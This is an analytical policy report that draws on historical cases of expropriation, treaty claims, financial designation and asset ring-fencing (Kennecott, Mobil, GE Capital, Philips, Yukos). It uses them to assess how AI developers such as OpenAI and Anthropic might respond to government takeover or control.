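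The most useful evidence would come from cases where profit and safety conflict. One test is whether a company still supports a bill after legislators remove the parts that hurt its rivals, for example by funding small developers' evaluations. Another is whether the leading company would accept a threshold that covered only the current leader. Congress could have given Becker's bank a similar test in 2015 by offering to replace the $50 billion threshold with risk indicators that still covered the bank.

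A company's private lobbying requests would reveal more about what it wants than its public essays. If it praised a bill in public while its lobbyists asked for a longer deadline or a narrower definition, its drafts and emails would show which changes it cared about most. Legislators could require companies to publish the amendments they ask for, which current disclosure forms do not require. A requested amendment would not prove that a company opposed regulation, since one that sincerely wants regulation may also object to a badly written clause.

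A developer's conduct before a law exists is also informative if it involves a sacrifice, such as delaying its own models or paying evaluators who are free to criticise it. A developer with only a policy paper has made no such sacrifice. This evidence is ambiguous if the company expects to win customers or avoid a takeover by looking responsible. It would be more persuasive if the company kept to the same rules after a competitor had overtaken it and officials had lost interest.

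## How multinational companies tried to deter expropriation

Lobbying can change a rule while legislators are still drafting it. Foreign mining and oil companies have often faced governments that had already decided to take a larger share of the profits, or the whole business. Some companies prepared years in advance by trying to make a seizure so expensive that the government would decide against it.

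### The obsolescing bargain

Raymond Vernon, a Harvard economist, described the companies' problem in his 1971 book *Sovereignty at Bay*. A government that lacks the money and skill to develop a mine has to offer a foreign company good terms. But the company cannot move the mine once it is built, so the government then has less reason to keep its promises. Vernon called this the obsolescing bargain. Eden, Lenway and Schuler (2004) explain in *From the Obsolescing Bargain to the Political Bargaining Model* that bargaining power shifts to the host country as the company's assets become hostages.

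Mines and oil fields fit this description well. The company spends most of the money before it sells anything, the deposit can stay valuable for decades, and the methods change slowly enough for local engineers to learn them. Some of the equipment has no other use. *Under One Roof* (Johns and Wellhausen 2016) contrasts an industrial boiler, which many businesses could use, with a dragline, a giant excavator built for one surface mine.

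In the takeover condition *sV* − *C* > *L*, *s* is the share of value that survives a seizure, and it rises as local staff learn the work. *L* is what the government gains by leaving the company alone, and it falls once the company has no further investment to offer. A company can delay that fall by always having another project planned.

### How Kennecott prepared

Two American companies, Anaconda and Kennecott, owned Chile's largest copper mines. Anaconda kept expanding and invested $347 million in Chile between 1945 and 1965. Kennecott invested only $53 million in its mine, El Teniente, according to *How Kennecott Succeeded in a Long-term Plan to Cut its Losses* (2011), a blog article. The political scientist Theodore Moran reports in *Transnational Strategies of Protection and Defense by Multinational Corporations* (1973) that Kennecott strengthened Chilean determination to take over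 the mine by telling Chile's Congress it planned no substantial new investment even if it got tax incentives. Robert Haldeman, who ran Kennecott's Chilean business, thought nationalisation was only a matter of time.

By the 1960s El Teniente needed a large investment to stop its output from falling. Eduardo Frei, who became president in 1964, wanted the state to buy into the mines. Kennecott surprised his negotiators by offering a majority stake, and then arranged the expansion so that many others would lose from a seizure:

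1. **It sold control but kept the management.** Chile bought 51% of the mine for $80 million. In return Kennecott got a management contract for at least ten years, a cut in its tax rate from over 80% to 44%, and an increase in the mine's official book value from $69 million to $286 million.
2. **It put in no new money of its own.** Kennecott lent the $80 million from the sale to the new joint venture. The US Export-Import Bank lent $110 million, and Chile's state copper corporation contributed $24 million.
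3. **It insured the loan.** The US government insured the $80 million plus interest against expropriation, which was more than the old book value of the whole business. The Chilean state also guaranteed the loan unconditionally, under New York law.
4. **It borrowed against future sales.** Kennecott signed long-term contracts to sell the extra copper to customers in Europe and Asia. It then sold the right to collect their payments, for $30 million to European banks and $15 million to Japanese institutions.

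Haldeman said the aim was that "nobody expropriates Kennecott without upsetting relations to customers, creditors, and governments on three continents".

The deal was also very profitable for Kennecott, which had been keeping less than $20 of every $100 of profit before tax. With a 49% share and a 44% tax rate, it would keep about $27. Kennecott also planned to raise yearly output from 189,000 to 280,000 tons. If profit grew in proportion, it would keep about $41 for every $100 the mine had earned before, doubling its income even though it gave up more than half of the mine.

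### What the two companies recovered

Anaconda earned about two-thirds of its worldwide profits in Chile and at first refused to sell any stake in its two main mines, according to Time's *Chile* (1969). In 1969 it gave in and sold 51% of them for bonds issued by a Chilean state company.

The constitutional amendment of July 1971 nationalised all of both companies' mines and cancelled the joint-venture contracts. Moran argues that Kennecott failed to prevent this because it had planned for a moderate successor to Frei, on whom some foreign pressure might have worked. Few people in Santiago had expected a mass movement for nationalisation.

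Kennecott's foreign allies also had less to lose than it had hoped. According to *Expropriation Without Compensation* (Edwards, 2025), Chile's state copper company took over the joint ventures' debts of about $700 million. Chilean output in 1971 was 13% above the best year under private management. Banks still expected repayment and customers still received copper, so they had little reason to fight for Kennecott.

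The profitable terms then counted against Kennecott. Chilean officials used the old book value to calculate the company's profit rate, which came to more than 200% for one year, and used that rate to work out the "excess profits" to deduct from its compensation. The deduction was $410 million, although Kennecott said it had earned only $253 million from the mine since 1955.

Edwards objects that the calculation also ignored risk, since investors need a higher return where they might lose everything. In his formula, the return they need in the risky country is:

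*r*ᴅ = (*r*ᴀ + *p*(1 − *β*)) / (1 − *p*(1 − *β*))

- *r*ᴀ is the return in a safe country.
- *p* is the probability of expropriation.
- *β* is the share of the value that the state would pay in compensation.

Kennecott's worldwide return was 11.6%. With a 10% chance of expropriation and compensation for half the value, the formula gives about 17.5%. (Edwards prints 22%, which does not follow from these numbers.) His corrected figure for Kennecott's average return in Chile is 32.3%, so a risk of that size would explain about 6 points of the 21-point gap between the Chilean and worldwide returns.

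Chile paid for the shares only after the 1973 coup, when the military government wanted better relations with the United States. In 1974 Anaconda settled for $253 million of the $325 million it had claimed, and Kennecott for $68 million of $276 million. Fortin, in *The Copper Policy of the Chilean Junta*, judges that Anaconda got close to what it had expected, while Kennecott got about half of its stated minimum.

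Anaconda did better on those figures, but Kennecott had already recovered its loan. Allende's government announced in February 1972 that it would pay Kennecott $84 million, and Moran puts the company's compensation at $93 million or more, including interest. Kennecott also took about $115 million in profits out of Chile from 1964 to 1970. If the 1974 settlement covered only its remaining shares, Kennecott received about four times the old book value in total.

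Anaconda, meanwhile, had to fight its own insurer, the Overseas Private Investment Corporation (OPIC), a US government agency. Arbitrators held OPIC liable for Anaconda's losses, according to the GAO, the US government's auditor. OPIC then went to court to overturn the decision in *Overseas Private Inv. Corp. v. Anaconda Co* (Flannery, 1976).

Kennecott's preparations therefore limited its losses but did not prevent the seizure. The comparison is an imperfect test, because Kennecott earned only 13% of its profits in Chile and could withstand giving up control. But the one large sum that Allende's government agreed to pay Kennecott was for a debt that the US government had insured. Shortly before the seizure, the CIA thought the companies were generally in a weak bargaining position because US insurance covered just over a fifth of their investment.

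Later investors in Chile used similar methods. The Escondida copper mine had Australian, British and Japanese owners, and almost 80% of its loans came from lenders in Japan, Germany and Finland that wanted to secure copper for their industries, according to The Northern Miner's *Escondida built on risk-sharing*. Escondida is still in private hands, but Chile has not tried to nationalise its large private mines since Escondida was financed, so nobody knows whether the lenders would have protected it.

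### Contracts and treaties

In a stabilisation clause, a government promises that later changes in the law will not apply to an investor, or that it will compensate the investor if they do. These clauses are weak because the state can override them by changing the law. Chile's constitutional amendment overrode its contracts with the copper companies, and the companies could only claim damages.

An investment treaty makes it harder for a government to decide such a claim in its own favour. Two states promise to treat each other's investors fairly and to compensate them for expropriation, and an investor can sue before international arbitrators. But arbitrators normally award money and do not return the mine, the case can take a decade, and the government may still refuse to pay. *Obsolescence of the obsolescing bargain* therefore goes too far in arguing that, because of these agreements, governments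 can no longer easily renegotiate a contract that has become too generous to the investor.

Treaties protect only investors from the partner country. A company whose home country has no treaty with the host can set up a holding company in a country that does, and transfer the investment to that holding company. Tribunals accept this if the company does it early enough, as two cases show.

| | Mobil in Venezuela | Philip Morris in Australia |
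|---|---|---|
| Restructuring | Put a Dutch company into the ownership chain in 2005 and 2006 | Moved its Australian business under a Hong Kong company in February 2011 |
| What had already happened | Venezuela had raised oil royalties | Australia had announced plain packaging for cigarettes in April 2010 |
| What the company sued over | Royalties, taxes and the 2007 nationalisation | The plain packaging law of 2011 |
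| Ruling | Mobil could sue over the nationalisation, but not over disputes older than the restructuring (2010) | The claim was an abuse of rights (2015) |

Philip Morris and Mobil both restructured to gain treaty protection, and neither tribunal thought that wrong in itself. The tribunals considered whether each company could already foresee the particular dispute when it restructured. Philip Morris restructured ten months after the government had announced the measure. Mobil restructured before Venezuela announced the takeover, although the government was already demanding more money from foreign oil companies. The Mobil ruling therefore allows a company to restructure in response to general political risk, but it is hard to say when a general risk becomes a foreseeable dispute.

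Mobil succeeded on this point, and the tribunal awarded it $1.6 billion in 2014, but a review committee annulled most of the award in 2017.

### When governments seize companies

The best statistical evidence comes from the oil industry. *Determinants of Nationalization in the Oil Sector* (Guriev, Kolotilin and Sonin, 2011) examines nationalisations around the world from 1960 to 2006. Governments were more likely to nationalise when oil prices were high and when political institutions put few constraints on them. An earlier version of the study counted 73 nationalisations up to 2002, most of them in the 1970s, according to the economists' summary on VoxEU.

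Foreign companies usually run oil fields more efficiently, so a government could do better by leaving them in place and taxing the extra profit than by seizing them. Guriev and colleagues argue that governments still seize companies when they are most valuable because nobody can force a government to keep to such a tax. A company is safe only while the government expects to gain more from future cooperation than from immediate seizure.

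Suppose a company earns $20 billion in a normal year and pays half in tax. Seizing it would bring the state another $10 billion this year, but worse management would cost the state $20 billion in later years, so the state leaves the company alone. If a temporary boom triples profit to $60 billion, a seizure would bring in an extra $30 billion at once, and the later loss would still be $20 billion.

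Chile tried the tax solution in 1969 with a reform that entitled the state to 91% of any revenue from copper prices above a set level, but it still nationalised the mines two years later.

The link with prices is less certain than 73 cases would suggest. There is only one world oil price, so the data contain just a few separate booms. Oil-producing countries also became more confident in the 1970s, which could have led them to nationalise whatever the oil price. The finding about institutions is better supported, because it also appears when Guriev and colleagues compare the same country at different times.

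Johns and Wellhausen studied why a government might seize one foreign company and spare another. They argue that a company's local suppliers lose business if the government mistreats it, so the suppliers use their influence to protect it. Their model also predicts that the same amount of business protects a company less when spread across more partners, because each partner is tempted to leave the effort to the others.

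They tested the theory on 94 arbitration cases that US companies brought against foreign governments between 2002 and 2012. Countries with more US supply-chain trade had fewer cases relative to the amount of US investment. The result was weak, reaching significance in three of four calculations and only at the 10% level. In a survey of US companies in Russia, those that bought less than a quarter of their supplies locally were much more worried about mistreatment than those that bought at least three-quarters locally. But only 56 of the 703 people contacted replied, and the eight companies with no Russian suppliers were the least worried of all.

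The survey more clearly supported another prediction, that governments are less likely to seize businesses they cannot run. Companies worried less about expropriation in industries where foreign firms held at least half of the market.

Johns and Wellhausen also compared two energy companies in Azerbaijan. BP, which led the drilling in the Caspian Sea, had many local suppliers, and executives in Baku told the researchers that these suppliers formed a protective "roof" over the company. The Turkish company Barmek ran Baku's power grid and relied on its friendship with a minister. After the minister's arrest in 2005, the authorities brought 30 criminal cases against Barmek's employees and then forced the company out. Barmek's only local suppliers were power plants, which could sell to the grid no matter who ran it. BP's suppliers may not fully explain the difference, since Azerbaijan depended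 heavily on oil revenue.

This research suggests that Kennecott's plan was also weak because its allies were mostly foreign banks and customers, which had fairly small sums at stake and little influence in Chilean politics. BP's allies, by contrast, were local businesses that the government had to keep dealing with.

### Barrick in Mali

A recent dispute in Mali had both conditions that Guriev and colleagues identified. The country was under military rule, and the price of gold roughly doubled between early 2024 and late 2025. The Canadian company Barrick owned 80% of the Loulo-Gounkoto gold mines and the state owned the other 20%. In 2023 Mali adopted a mining code that gave the state a larger share of the industry's income. Barrick argued that its older agreements exempted it from the code.

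Mali detained four Barrick employees in November 2024. Barrick began arbitration in December, but the government still removed about three tonnes of gold from the site in January 2025. In June a Malian court put the mines under a temporary administrator, so Barrick lost control of them, though it kept its shares.

The two sides settled in November 2025. Barrick withdrew the arbitration, and Mali dropped the charges and agreed to release the employees and return control of the mines. Press reports put Barrick's payment at about $430 million and said the company had accepted the new code. The contracts and the arbitration may have helped Barrick get the mines back, but they did not preserve its old terms. Mali had also lost income while the mines were closed, and it is unclear from the outcome whether that or the legal pressure mattered more.

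### What carries over to AI developers

An AI developer resembles a mining company in that it spends heavily before it earns anything and cannot easily move its data centres, but its other assets are very different.

| | Mine | AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Can the owner take the asset abroad? | No | It can copy model weights if the law allows, but not data centres |
| How long does the asset stay valuable? | Often decades | A model can fall behind within a year |
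| Who can run it after a seizure? | Local engineers, once they have the skills | Mostly the existing staff, who can resign |
| Which government is the threat? | Usually a foreign one | Usually the company's own |
| Can the company use an investment treaty? | Often | Usually not, though some foreign investors may |

A developer's best protection is probably that its models quickly become outdated. A government that seized the El Teniente mine could keep mining copper for decades, but one that seized an AI developer would soon need a new model from its researchers, who can credibly threaten to resign. When OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and he was back within days. If AI systems took over most of the research, though, the developer's bargaining power could fade as a mining company's does.

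A developer could keep a copy of its model abroad and continue without its American data centres, if it could find enough chips elsewhere. This option matters less than it may seem, because a government can also take a copy while the developer keeps working. The government might then get much of what it wanted without expropriating anyone, whereas a state that wants a mine's profits has to take them from the owner.

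The oil studies suggest that AI companies could face expropriation even though their models quickly become outdated. A government might accept the loss of future models if the current one were valuable enough, for example because it gave a decisive military advantage. A sudden jump in capability could then make expropriation more likely, as an oil boom does. The risk in any given year should be lower in the United States because its courts and legislatures are stronger than those of most countries in these studies.

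Kennecott's methods would be harder for an American developer to use. Kennecott could hope Washington would pressure Chile, but no foreign government has comparable power over Washington. American suppliers, customers and lenders would be more useful allies, as local suppliers were for BP. Giving the government shares would not be enough, since Chile already owned 51% of El Teniente when it took the rest.

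Investment treaties do not normally let a company sue its own government. A company might change its nationality by moving its legal seat abroad, but Philip Morris lost its case because it restructured after the government announced its policy. A developer that waited until a takeover law was about to pass would face the same objection. If the bill had little chance of passing when the developer moved, the dispute might not count as foreseeable.

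Some foreign shareholders could bring their own claims. The US trade agreements with Singapore and South Korea let investors from those countries sue the United States, and Singapore's sovereign wealth fund GIC has invested in Anthropic. SoftBank, a large Japanese shareholder in OpenAI, has no such right because no US treaty with Japan provides it. Even investors covered by a treaty might recover nothing. The agreement with South Korea lets a government take measures it considers necessary for its essential security, and arbitrators must accept this exception if the government invokes it.

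## Restructuring the company and ring-fencing its assets

Mobil's Dutch holding company gave it the right to sue Venezuela but could not keep the government out of the oil fields. Other reorganisations are more ambitious. A company can change its business until it no longer meets the condition for state control. Or it can ring-fence its assets in case of a takeover, putting them into separate legal entities so that whoever controls one part of the business does not control the rest. Ring-fencing leaves the government's power intact but reduces what the government gets by using it.

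### Four systemically important companies

The clearest examples of companies escaping a trigger after it had applied to them come from American finance. After the 2008 crisis, Congress created the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a panel of regulators led by the Treasury Secretary. The council can designate a nonbank financial company as systemically important if it decides that the company's distress could threaten the country's financial stability. The Federal Reserve then supervises the company under stricter standards.

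Designation is much milder than a takeover. It also depends on the council's judgement of ten factors listed in the law, so a company cannot avoid it by staying just under a fixed threshold. But the council must review each designation at least once a year, and it can lift one by a two-thirds vote that includes the chair's. The council designated four companies in 2013 and 2014, and none of them is still designated.

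| | Designated | Main response | Total assets | Freed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GE Capital | July 2013 | Sold most of its business | $549 billion in 2012, $265 billion by early 2016 | June 2016, by the council |
| MetLife | December 2014 | Sued, and spun off a business | About $900 billion when designated; the spun-off business had about $240 billion | March 2016, by a court |
| AIG | July 2013 | Waited, and sold some businesses | $549 billion in 2012, $498 billion in 2016 | September 2017, by the council |
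| Prudential | September 2013 | Contested the label in reviews, and waited | $709 billion in 2012, $832 billion in 2017 | October 2018, by the council |

GE Capital, the lending arm of General Electric (GE), changed the most. It had sold about $272 billion of assets since 2012, according to the Financial Stability Oversight Council's (2016) explanation of the release. Its short-term borrowing, which lenders can refuse to renew in a panic, fell from $98 billion to $14 billion. The Bipartisan Policy Center noted that the Federal Reserve had postponed some of its new requirements until January 2018 to give the company time to shrink, so GE Capital was released before they applied.

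Part of the improvement came from moving risk to the parent company. GE guaranteed or took over nearly all of GE Capital's debt. It also replaced GE Capital's credit lines from 54 financial institutions with a single line from GE, which itself had lines from 44 institutions. The council accepted this because lenders would now lose money only if GE, an industrial company, also got into trouble.

It is unclear how much of this GE did to escape the designation. When it announced the sales in April 2015, it gave four reasons: the market had turned against lenders that depended on wholesale funding, some of the assets were worth more to other owners, prices were good, and it wanted a finance arm that fitted its industrial business. Escaping the designation was not one of them, although GE Capital asked to be released from it as soon as it had sold enough.

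MetLife, a life insurer, sued in January 2015 and won in March 2016. Judge Rosemary Collyer found that the council had departed from its own standards and refused to consider what the label would cost MetLife, according to Courthouse News. Two months before the ruling, MetLife had announced it would separate much of its American retail business. Its chief executive, Steven Kandarian, said the risk of higher capital requirements had contributed to the decision (InvestmentNews, *MetLife weighs spinoff of domestic retail business as CEO seeks less oversight*).

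MetLife completed the spin-off in August 2017, more than a year after the ruling, so the spin-off did not free the company. MetLife may have gone ahead because it feared losing the government's appeal, or because the split made business sense anyway. Kandarian had also said he wanted to focus on businesses that needed less capital and produced more cash, according to Banking Finance Law Daily (2016). The appeal court never decided the case, because the Trump administration dropped the appeal in January 2018, as Fox Business' *Court Drops Government's Appeal of MetLife Case* reported.

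AIG, the insurer the government had rescued in 2008, was in less of a hurry to lose the label. Its chief executive, Peter Hancock, doubted that doing so would bring significant benefits, and in November 2015 he rejected a plan by the investor Carl Icahn to split the company in three, according to ThinkAdvisor's *MetLife unit’s SIFI off-ramp may pressure AIG as Icahn looms* (2016). The council's review of AIG, *Notice and Explanation of the Basis*, records that the company twice asked for more time in 2016. On 1 November, a week before the presidential election, AIG said it would not contest the designation. It asked to be released from it the following July, under a new administration.

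Minutes published by the Financial Stability Oversight Council show that it voted six to three to release AIG, with one member recused. That was exactly the two-thirds required. If the recused member had been counted in the total, the share would have been 60% and AIG would have kept the label.

Janet Yellen, then chair of the Federal Reserve, pointed out in a Federal Reserve (2017) statement that AIG had shed more than $500 billion of assets since the crisis. But AIG had shed about $500 billion of that by the end of 2012, before the council designated it. Part of what changed later was the council's own analysis. The council re-examined how policyholders behave when an insurer is in trouble and concluded that AIG would probably have to sell fewer assets in a hurry than it had previously thought.

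Prudential, another life insurer, shed its designation even though it had grown. In November 2016, nine days after the election, it asked the council to delay its review until the MetLife appeal was decided, and a year later it asked the council to resume. The council's *Notice and Explanation of the Basis* (2018) acknowledges that parts of the business had not changed materially. Prudential's debt had fallen relative to its equity, but its total assets had grown 17%. The council voted unanimously to remove the designation, according to Insurance Journal's *Treasury Erases ‘Too-Big-to-Fail’ Label on Prudential* (2018).

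### What four cases can show

The council designated GE Capital and AIG on the same day, and each had about $549 billion of assets at the end of 2012. GE Capital cut its assets by more than half and lost its designation in three years, while AIG cut its assets by 9% and lost its designation 15 months after GE Capital. If removing the designation is the only measure, AIG got nearly the same result with a much smaller cut.

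However, it did so after a change of government. In April 2017 President Trump signed an order shielding insurers from the designation process for at least 180 days, according to ThinkAdvisor's *Trump's FSOC Works With MetLife to End SIFI Court Fight* (2018). The council never released an insurer under the administration that had designated it, and AIG did not ask to be released during that time. Nobody can say whether AIG would have succeeded if it had asked in 2016, or whether MetLife would have won its appeal if the election had gone the other way.

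The comparison can't give the odds of success for any strategy, because it covers only four companies and one election, and almost every company responded differently. It does show that a company didn't have to shrink to be released, since Prudential grew. Shrinking may well have been enough, though, since GE Capital, which did shrink, is the only one of the four that the council released under the government that had designated it.

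Congress had also allowed a designated company to change and then ask the council to reconsider the designation. If the law provided no way to reverse a takeover, restructuring afterward would be of little use, so a developer would have to restructure beforehand. The FRONTIER Act is closer to the financial rules, because a final order would expire unless the Secretary of Commerce renewed it.

GE Capital's method would also be harder for an AI developer to copy. A loan book threatens the financial system less when several buyers own it than when one fragile lender does. But selling a model that can help someone build a biological weapon doesn't remove that ability, and an order under the FRONTIER Act would bind the buyer as a successor. A developer could sell its chips or a consumer app, but neither sale would remove the reason for the order. Splitting into smaller firms, as some Japanese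 owners may have done, wouldn't help either if the law counted affiliates together.

The Sanders share levy would force companies to restructure by separating their AI business from the rest. Google's owners, for example, would keep their full stake in advertising, while the government took half of the AI business.

### How ring-fencing works

A government that seizes a company gets what the company owns, which may be less than what the company uses. Owners have four common ways to widen that gap.

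| Device | Who holds the asset | What it does in a takeover | Weak point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holding company | A parent or sister company | The seized company brings only its own assets with it | A law can cover the whole group |
| Licence | A separate owner, which lets the operating company use the asset | The owner can end the licence if the contract allows it | The state may use the asset without permission |
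| Trust | A trustee, who must use it for named people or a stated purpose | The old owners cannot hand it over, even under pressure | The trustee has to obey the courts where it is based |
| Foundation | A legal entity with a board but no shareholders | There are no shares in the foundation to seize | Few people can hold the board to account |

The last two separate ownership from control. A Dutch foundation, for example, can hold a company's shares and issue receipts for them. The receipt holders get the dividends, but the foundation's board votes the shares, so someone who seizes the receipts doesn't gain control of the company.

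In the takeover condition *sV* − *C* > *L*, ring-fencing lowers *s*, the share of the company's value that survives a seizure. Suppose a developer is worth $500 billion to the state, 60% of that value would survive a seizure, the seizure would cost $100 billion, and leaving the developer alone is worth $150 billion. A takeover then yields $300 billion − $100 billion = $200 billion, which is more than the state gets by leaving the developer alone. If the developer first moves model files and patents that account for $150 billion of the surviving value to an entity the government cannot reach, the yield falls to $50 billion, and a takeover is no longer worthwhile. But if officials can reach that entity for another $10 billion in legal costs, the yield is $190 billion, so a takeover is worthwhile again and the developer has gained almost nothing.

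### Philips and Yukos

Philips, the Dutch electronics company, prepared for a German invasion by arranging for trustees to take over its foreign businesses. A bank in Hartford, Connecticut, became trustee for the American businesses, and a British bank became trustee for the British ones. When Germany invaded the Netherlands in May 1940, Philips moved its legal seat to Curaçao, a Dutch colony in the Caribbean, and several of its leaders escaped abroad.

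The trusts protected Philips from governments on both sides of the war. German officials took charge of the factories in Eindhoven, but they could not use the parent company to give orders to its American subsidiary. The trusts also gave the United States and Britain less reason to confiscate the subsidiaries as enemy property, because American and British nationals controlled them.

The separation was real, and it later caused problems for Philips. The American trust lasted into the 1980s, and North American Philips became used to making its own decisions. When Philips developed a video recorder system called V2000, North American Philips declined to sell it and sold Japanese VHS machines instead.

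Yukos, once Russia's largest oil company, used Dutch foundations in a similar way. Russian authorities billed it more than $20 billion in taxes, and in December 2004 they auctioned its main production unit, which the state oil company Rosneft soon acquired. Yukos also owned stakes in a Lithuanian refinery and a Slovak pipeline company through a chain of Dutch companies. In 2005 its managers transferred the shares of one of these Dutch companies to a foundation, leaving the company above it with depositary receipts for the shares.

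A Russian court declared Yukos bankrupt in 2006. The Russian receiver dismissed the directors of the top Dutch company and sold its shares in 2007, which should have given the buyer a claim to everything that company owned. The former managers challenged this in the Dutch courts. In 2019 the Dutch Supreme Court ruled in their favour because the Russian bankruptcy had violated basic principles of fair procedure, so the Netherlands did not have to recognise the receiver's actions.

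The managers had meanwhile sold the refinery stake for about $1.5 billion, so ring-fencing saved a substantial sum, but Yukos lost everything it had in Russia, including oil fields worth many times as much. The foundations alone would probably not have kept the receiver from taking control. The judges refused to help the receiver because they considered the Russian proceedings unfair, and they might have let a receiver from a fair bankruptcy take over.

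In both cases the assets that survived were outside the hostile government's territory, and the people in charge of them answered to another country's courts. A company that sets up a trust or foundation under the government it fears has neither advantage.

### OpenAI's foundation

In October 2025, OpenAI reorganised its business as OpenAI Group PBC, a public benefit corporation. Directors of this type of for-profit company must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' financial interests. The non-profit OpenAI Foundation received about 26% of the shares and Microsoft about 27%. The foundation can appoint all of the company's directors and replace them at any time, and one of its committees can halt the release of a model on safety grounds.

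Under these rights, a hostile investor could buy every share on the market and still not choose a single director. The same would apply to a government that bought ordinary shares, as the Trump administration has done at other companies.

A government order, by contrast, does not depend on votes. If the Secretary of Commerce suspended a model under the FRONTIER Act, the foundation could appoint new directors, but they would also have to obey the order or challenge it in court. The company's public purpose would not help much. Directors can cite it when shareholders complain about lost profits, but it is not a defence to a statute.

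The non-profit even gives officials another means of influencing the company, because state attorneys general supervise charities. OpenAI could not comfortably complete its reorganisation until the attorneys general of Delaware and California had agreed not to oppose it, and they attached conditions on safety and governance. A developer with ordinary shareholders would not have had to negotiate its structure with them in this way.

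### Anthropic's trust and founder share

Anthropic, also a public benefit corporation, described a more elaborate structure when it filed to go public on 26 October 2026. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, explains its five classes of shares. The public can buy Class A shares. Class N shares, held mainly by business partners such as Amazon and Google, have no votes except where the law requires them. Two other classes consist of a single share each:

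- **Class T** belongs to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees use it to elect a majority of the board. It has no expiry date.
- **Class F** belongs to a company owned by Anthropic's seven co-founders. It carries 50.1% of the votes on almost everything else, including the election of the remaining directors. It disappears if fewer than three of the founders remain in that company for 90 days.

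The trustees' power has some limits. According to *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, a board committee can object to the trust's choice for one particular seat and let employees decide. Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and that the trust will run the company only once enough founders have left. Popular AI (2026) points out in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* that the trustees also have no authority over strategy or daily management.

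A hostile investor could do even less here than at most technology companies. The Class A shares together carry 49.9% of the general votes, so the founders would win even if every other shareholder opposed them. If the US government acquired half of the Class A shares, it would have about 25% of the general votes and could not elect a director without the founders' support.

The Sanders levy would get around this if courts read it literally, because it applies to each class of equity. Class T has one share, so Anthropic would have to issue a second one to the government. The trustees and the government would then each have one vote in electing a majority of the board, and neither could elect any of those directors without the other. The same would happen to the founders' share. Anthropic could argue that a share with no claim on profits is not equity under a tax law. Even if it won, the bill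 would still let its commission place government representatives on the company's board.

Class T and Class F would protect Anthropic from an emergency order no better than OpenAI's foundation would protect OpenAI, but they would affect who decides how to respond. Trustees with a public mission might be more willing than ordinary investors to give up revenue, and perhaps to accept government control if they thought it would make the technology safer. Concentrated control also means officials have fewer people to persuade. At Anthropic, the agreement of four founders would decide most shareholder votes, while at a company with thousands of influential shareholders, officials might have to persuade many of them.

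Neither company has presented its structure as a defence against the state. Philips's trusts were written for an invasion, and it is hard to know whether Anthropic's trust contains a similar emergency clause. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post written shortly before the company's S-1 filing, noted that the trust agreement was not public. Even with such a clause, Anthropic's location would be a problem. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives Delaware as its state of incorporation and San Francisco as its address, so an American court could enforce an order against the company directly.

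### Where legal separation stops working

Legislators can write a rule that ignores the boundaries between companies, as the FRONTIER Act's sponsors did for emergency orders. GE's reorganisation shows how such a rule works. In December 2015 GE merged the designated company into itself and moved the business to a new subsidiary. The designation moved with the business, and the subsidiary had to wait for the council's vote.

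Placing a regulated business inside a larger group may not help either. The council can designate only predominantly financial companies, meaning those with at least 85% of their revenue or assets in finance, counting subsidiaries. General Electric also made jet engines and turbines, but the council could designate its lending subsidiary.

Courts are more cautious than legislators about holding one company responsible for another. In United States v. Bestfoods (1998), the US Supreme Court confirmed that a parent company is not normally liable for what its subsidiary does. Judges make an exception when owners abuse the separation, for example by mixing the two companies' money or using a shell company to commit fraud. They can also undo a transfer that a company made to keep assets away from its creditors. That could matter under the Sanders levy, because the government would be a creditor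 of any company that owed the tax.

In wartime or a similar emergency, officials may act before a judge rules. General Aniline & Film, a large American maker of dyes and photographic film, belonged to a Swiss company that had once been tied to the German chemical group IG Farben. The Swiss company insisted it had cut those ties in 1940, but the US government considered it a front for IG Farben and took over the American business in 1942. The litigation lasted two decades and ended in a settlement that divided the proceeds of a sale. The government did not take over Philips's American business, which had a Connecticut bank as trustee.

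A government can also take control of particular decisions without changing who owns the company, as the Dutch government did at the chipmaker Nexperia in 2025. A licence is weak protection against the US government, because US law lets it use a patented invention without permission. The owner can only sue for compensation.

The greatest weakness of ring-fencing is that the assets and staff can remain within the government's physical reach. Suppose a developer puts its model weights in a foundation, its chips in a leasing company and its researchers in a third company. If the weights are on servers in Virginia and the researchers work in San Francisco, officials can serve orders on all three entities on the same day. They may not even need the developer's cooperation. Anthropic, for example, trains and runs its models largely in data centres owned by Amazon and Google, whose staff can switch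 off the machines even though their shares in Anthropic carry almost no votes.

A developer could make the separation real by giving the foundation independent directors, storing the weights elsewhere and requiring the research company to ask for access. But researchers work with the weights and the chips every day, and each request would slow them down. If the foundation approved every request automatically, they could work as before, but a court would have good reason to treat the three companies as one.

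## Moving the company or its work abroad

A developer could move abroad to get out of its government's physical reach. It can move its legal seat, intellectual property, computing and people separately, and each move weakens a different power of the home government.

| What moves | What the home government loses | What it keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Legal seat | The use of its company law, and some tax | Power over staff, offices, data centres and sales on its territory |
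| Intellectual property, such as model weights and patents | The chance to seize the only copy | Power to demand an export licence first, and control of any copy left behind |
| Computing | The ability to enter the building and switch off the machines | Control over exports of new chips, and over domestic cloud companies that run sites abroad |
| People | The ability to question them or serve orders on them in person | Rules that follow its citizens abroad, and power over anyone who comes back |

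Each move also gives a second government power over that part of the company. The legal seat is the cheapest to move, but moving it alone does little to protect the company from an emergency order. To keep a frontier model out of its home government's reach, a developer would have to move the weights and enough computing power to run them. To stay at the frontier, it would also have to move the researchers who could build the next model.

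### Corporate inversions

In a corporate inversion, an American company becomes the subsidiary of a foreign parent, usually to pay less tax, while its managers and factories stay where they are. Until 2004 a company could do this by registering a new parent in Bermuda and exchanging its shares for the parent's.

Congress then introduced two ownership lines. They depend on how much of the new parent belongs to the American company's former shareholders. In a merger paid for entirely in shares, that is roughly:

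*U* / (*U* + *F*)

- *U* is the value of the American company.
- *F* is the value of the foreign company it merges with.

If the result is 80% or more, US tax law treats the parent as American, so the move saves no tax. Between 60% and 80%, the parent counts as foreign, but the company loses some tax benefits for ten years. Neither penalty applies below 60%. Groups that do substantial business in the new country are exempt. Since 2012, that has meant having at least a quarter of their employees, assets and income there.

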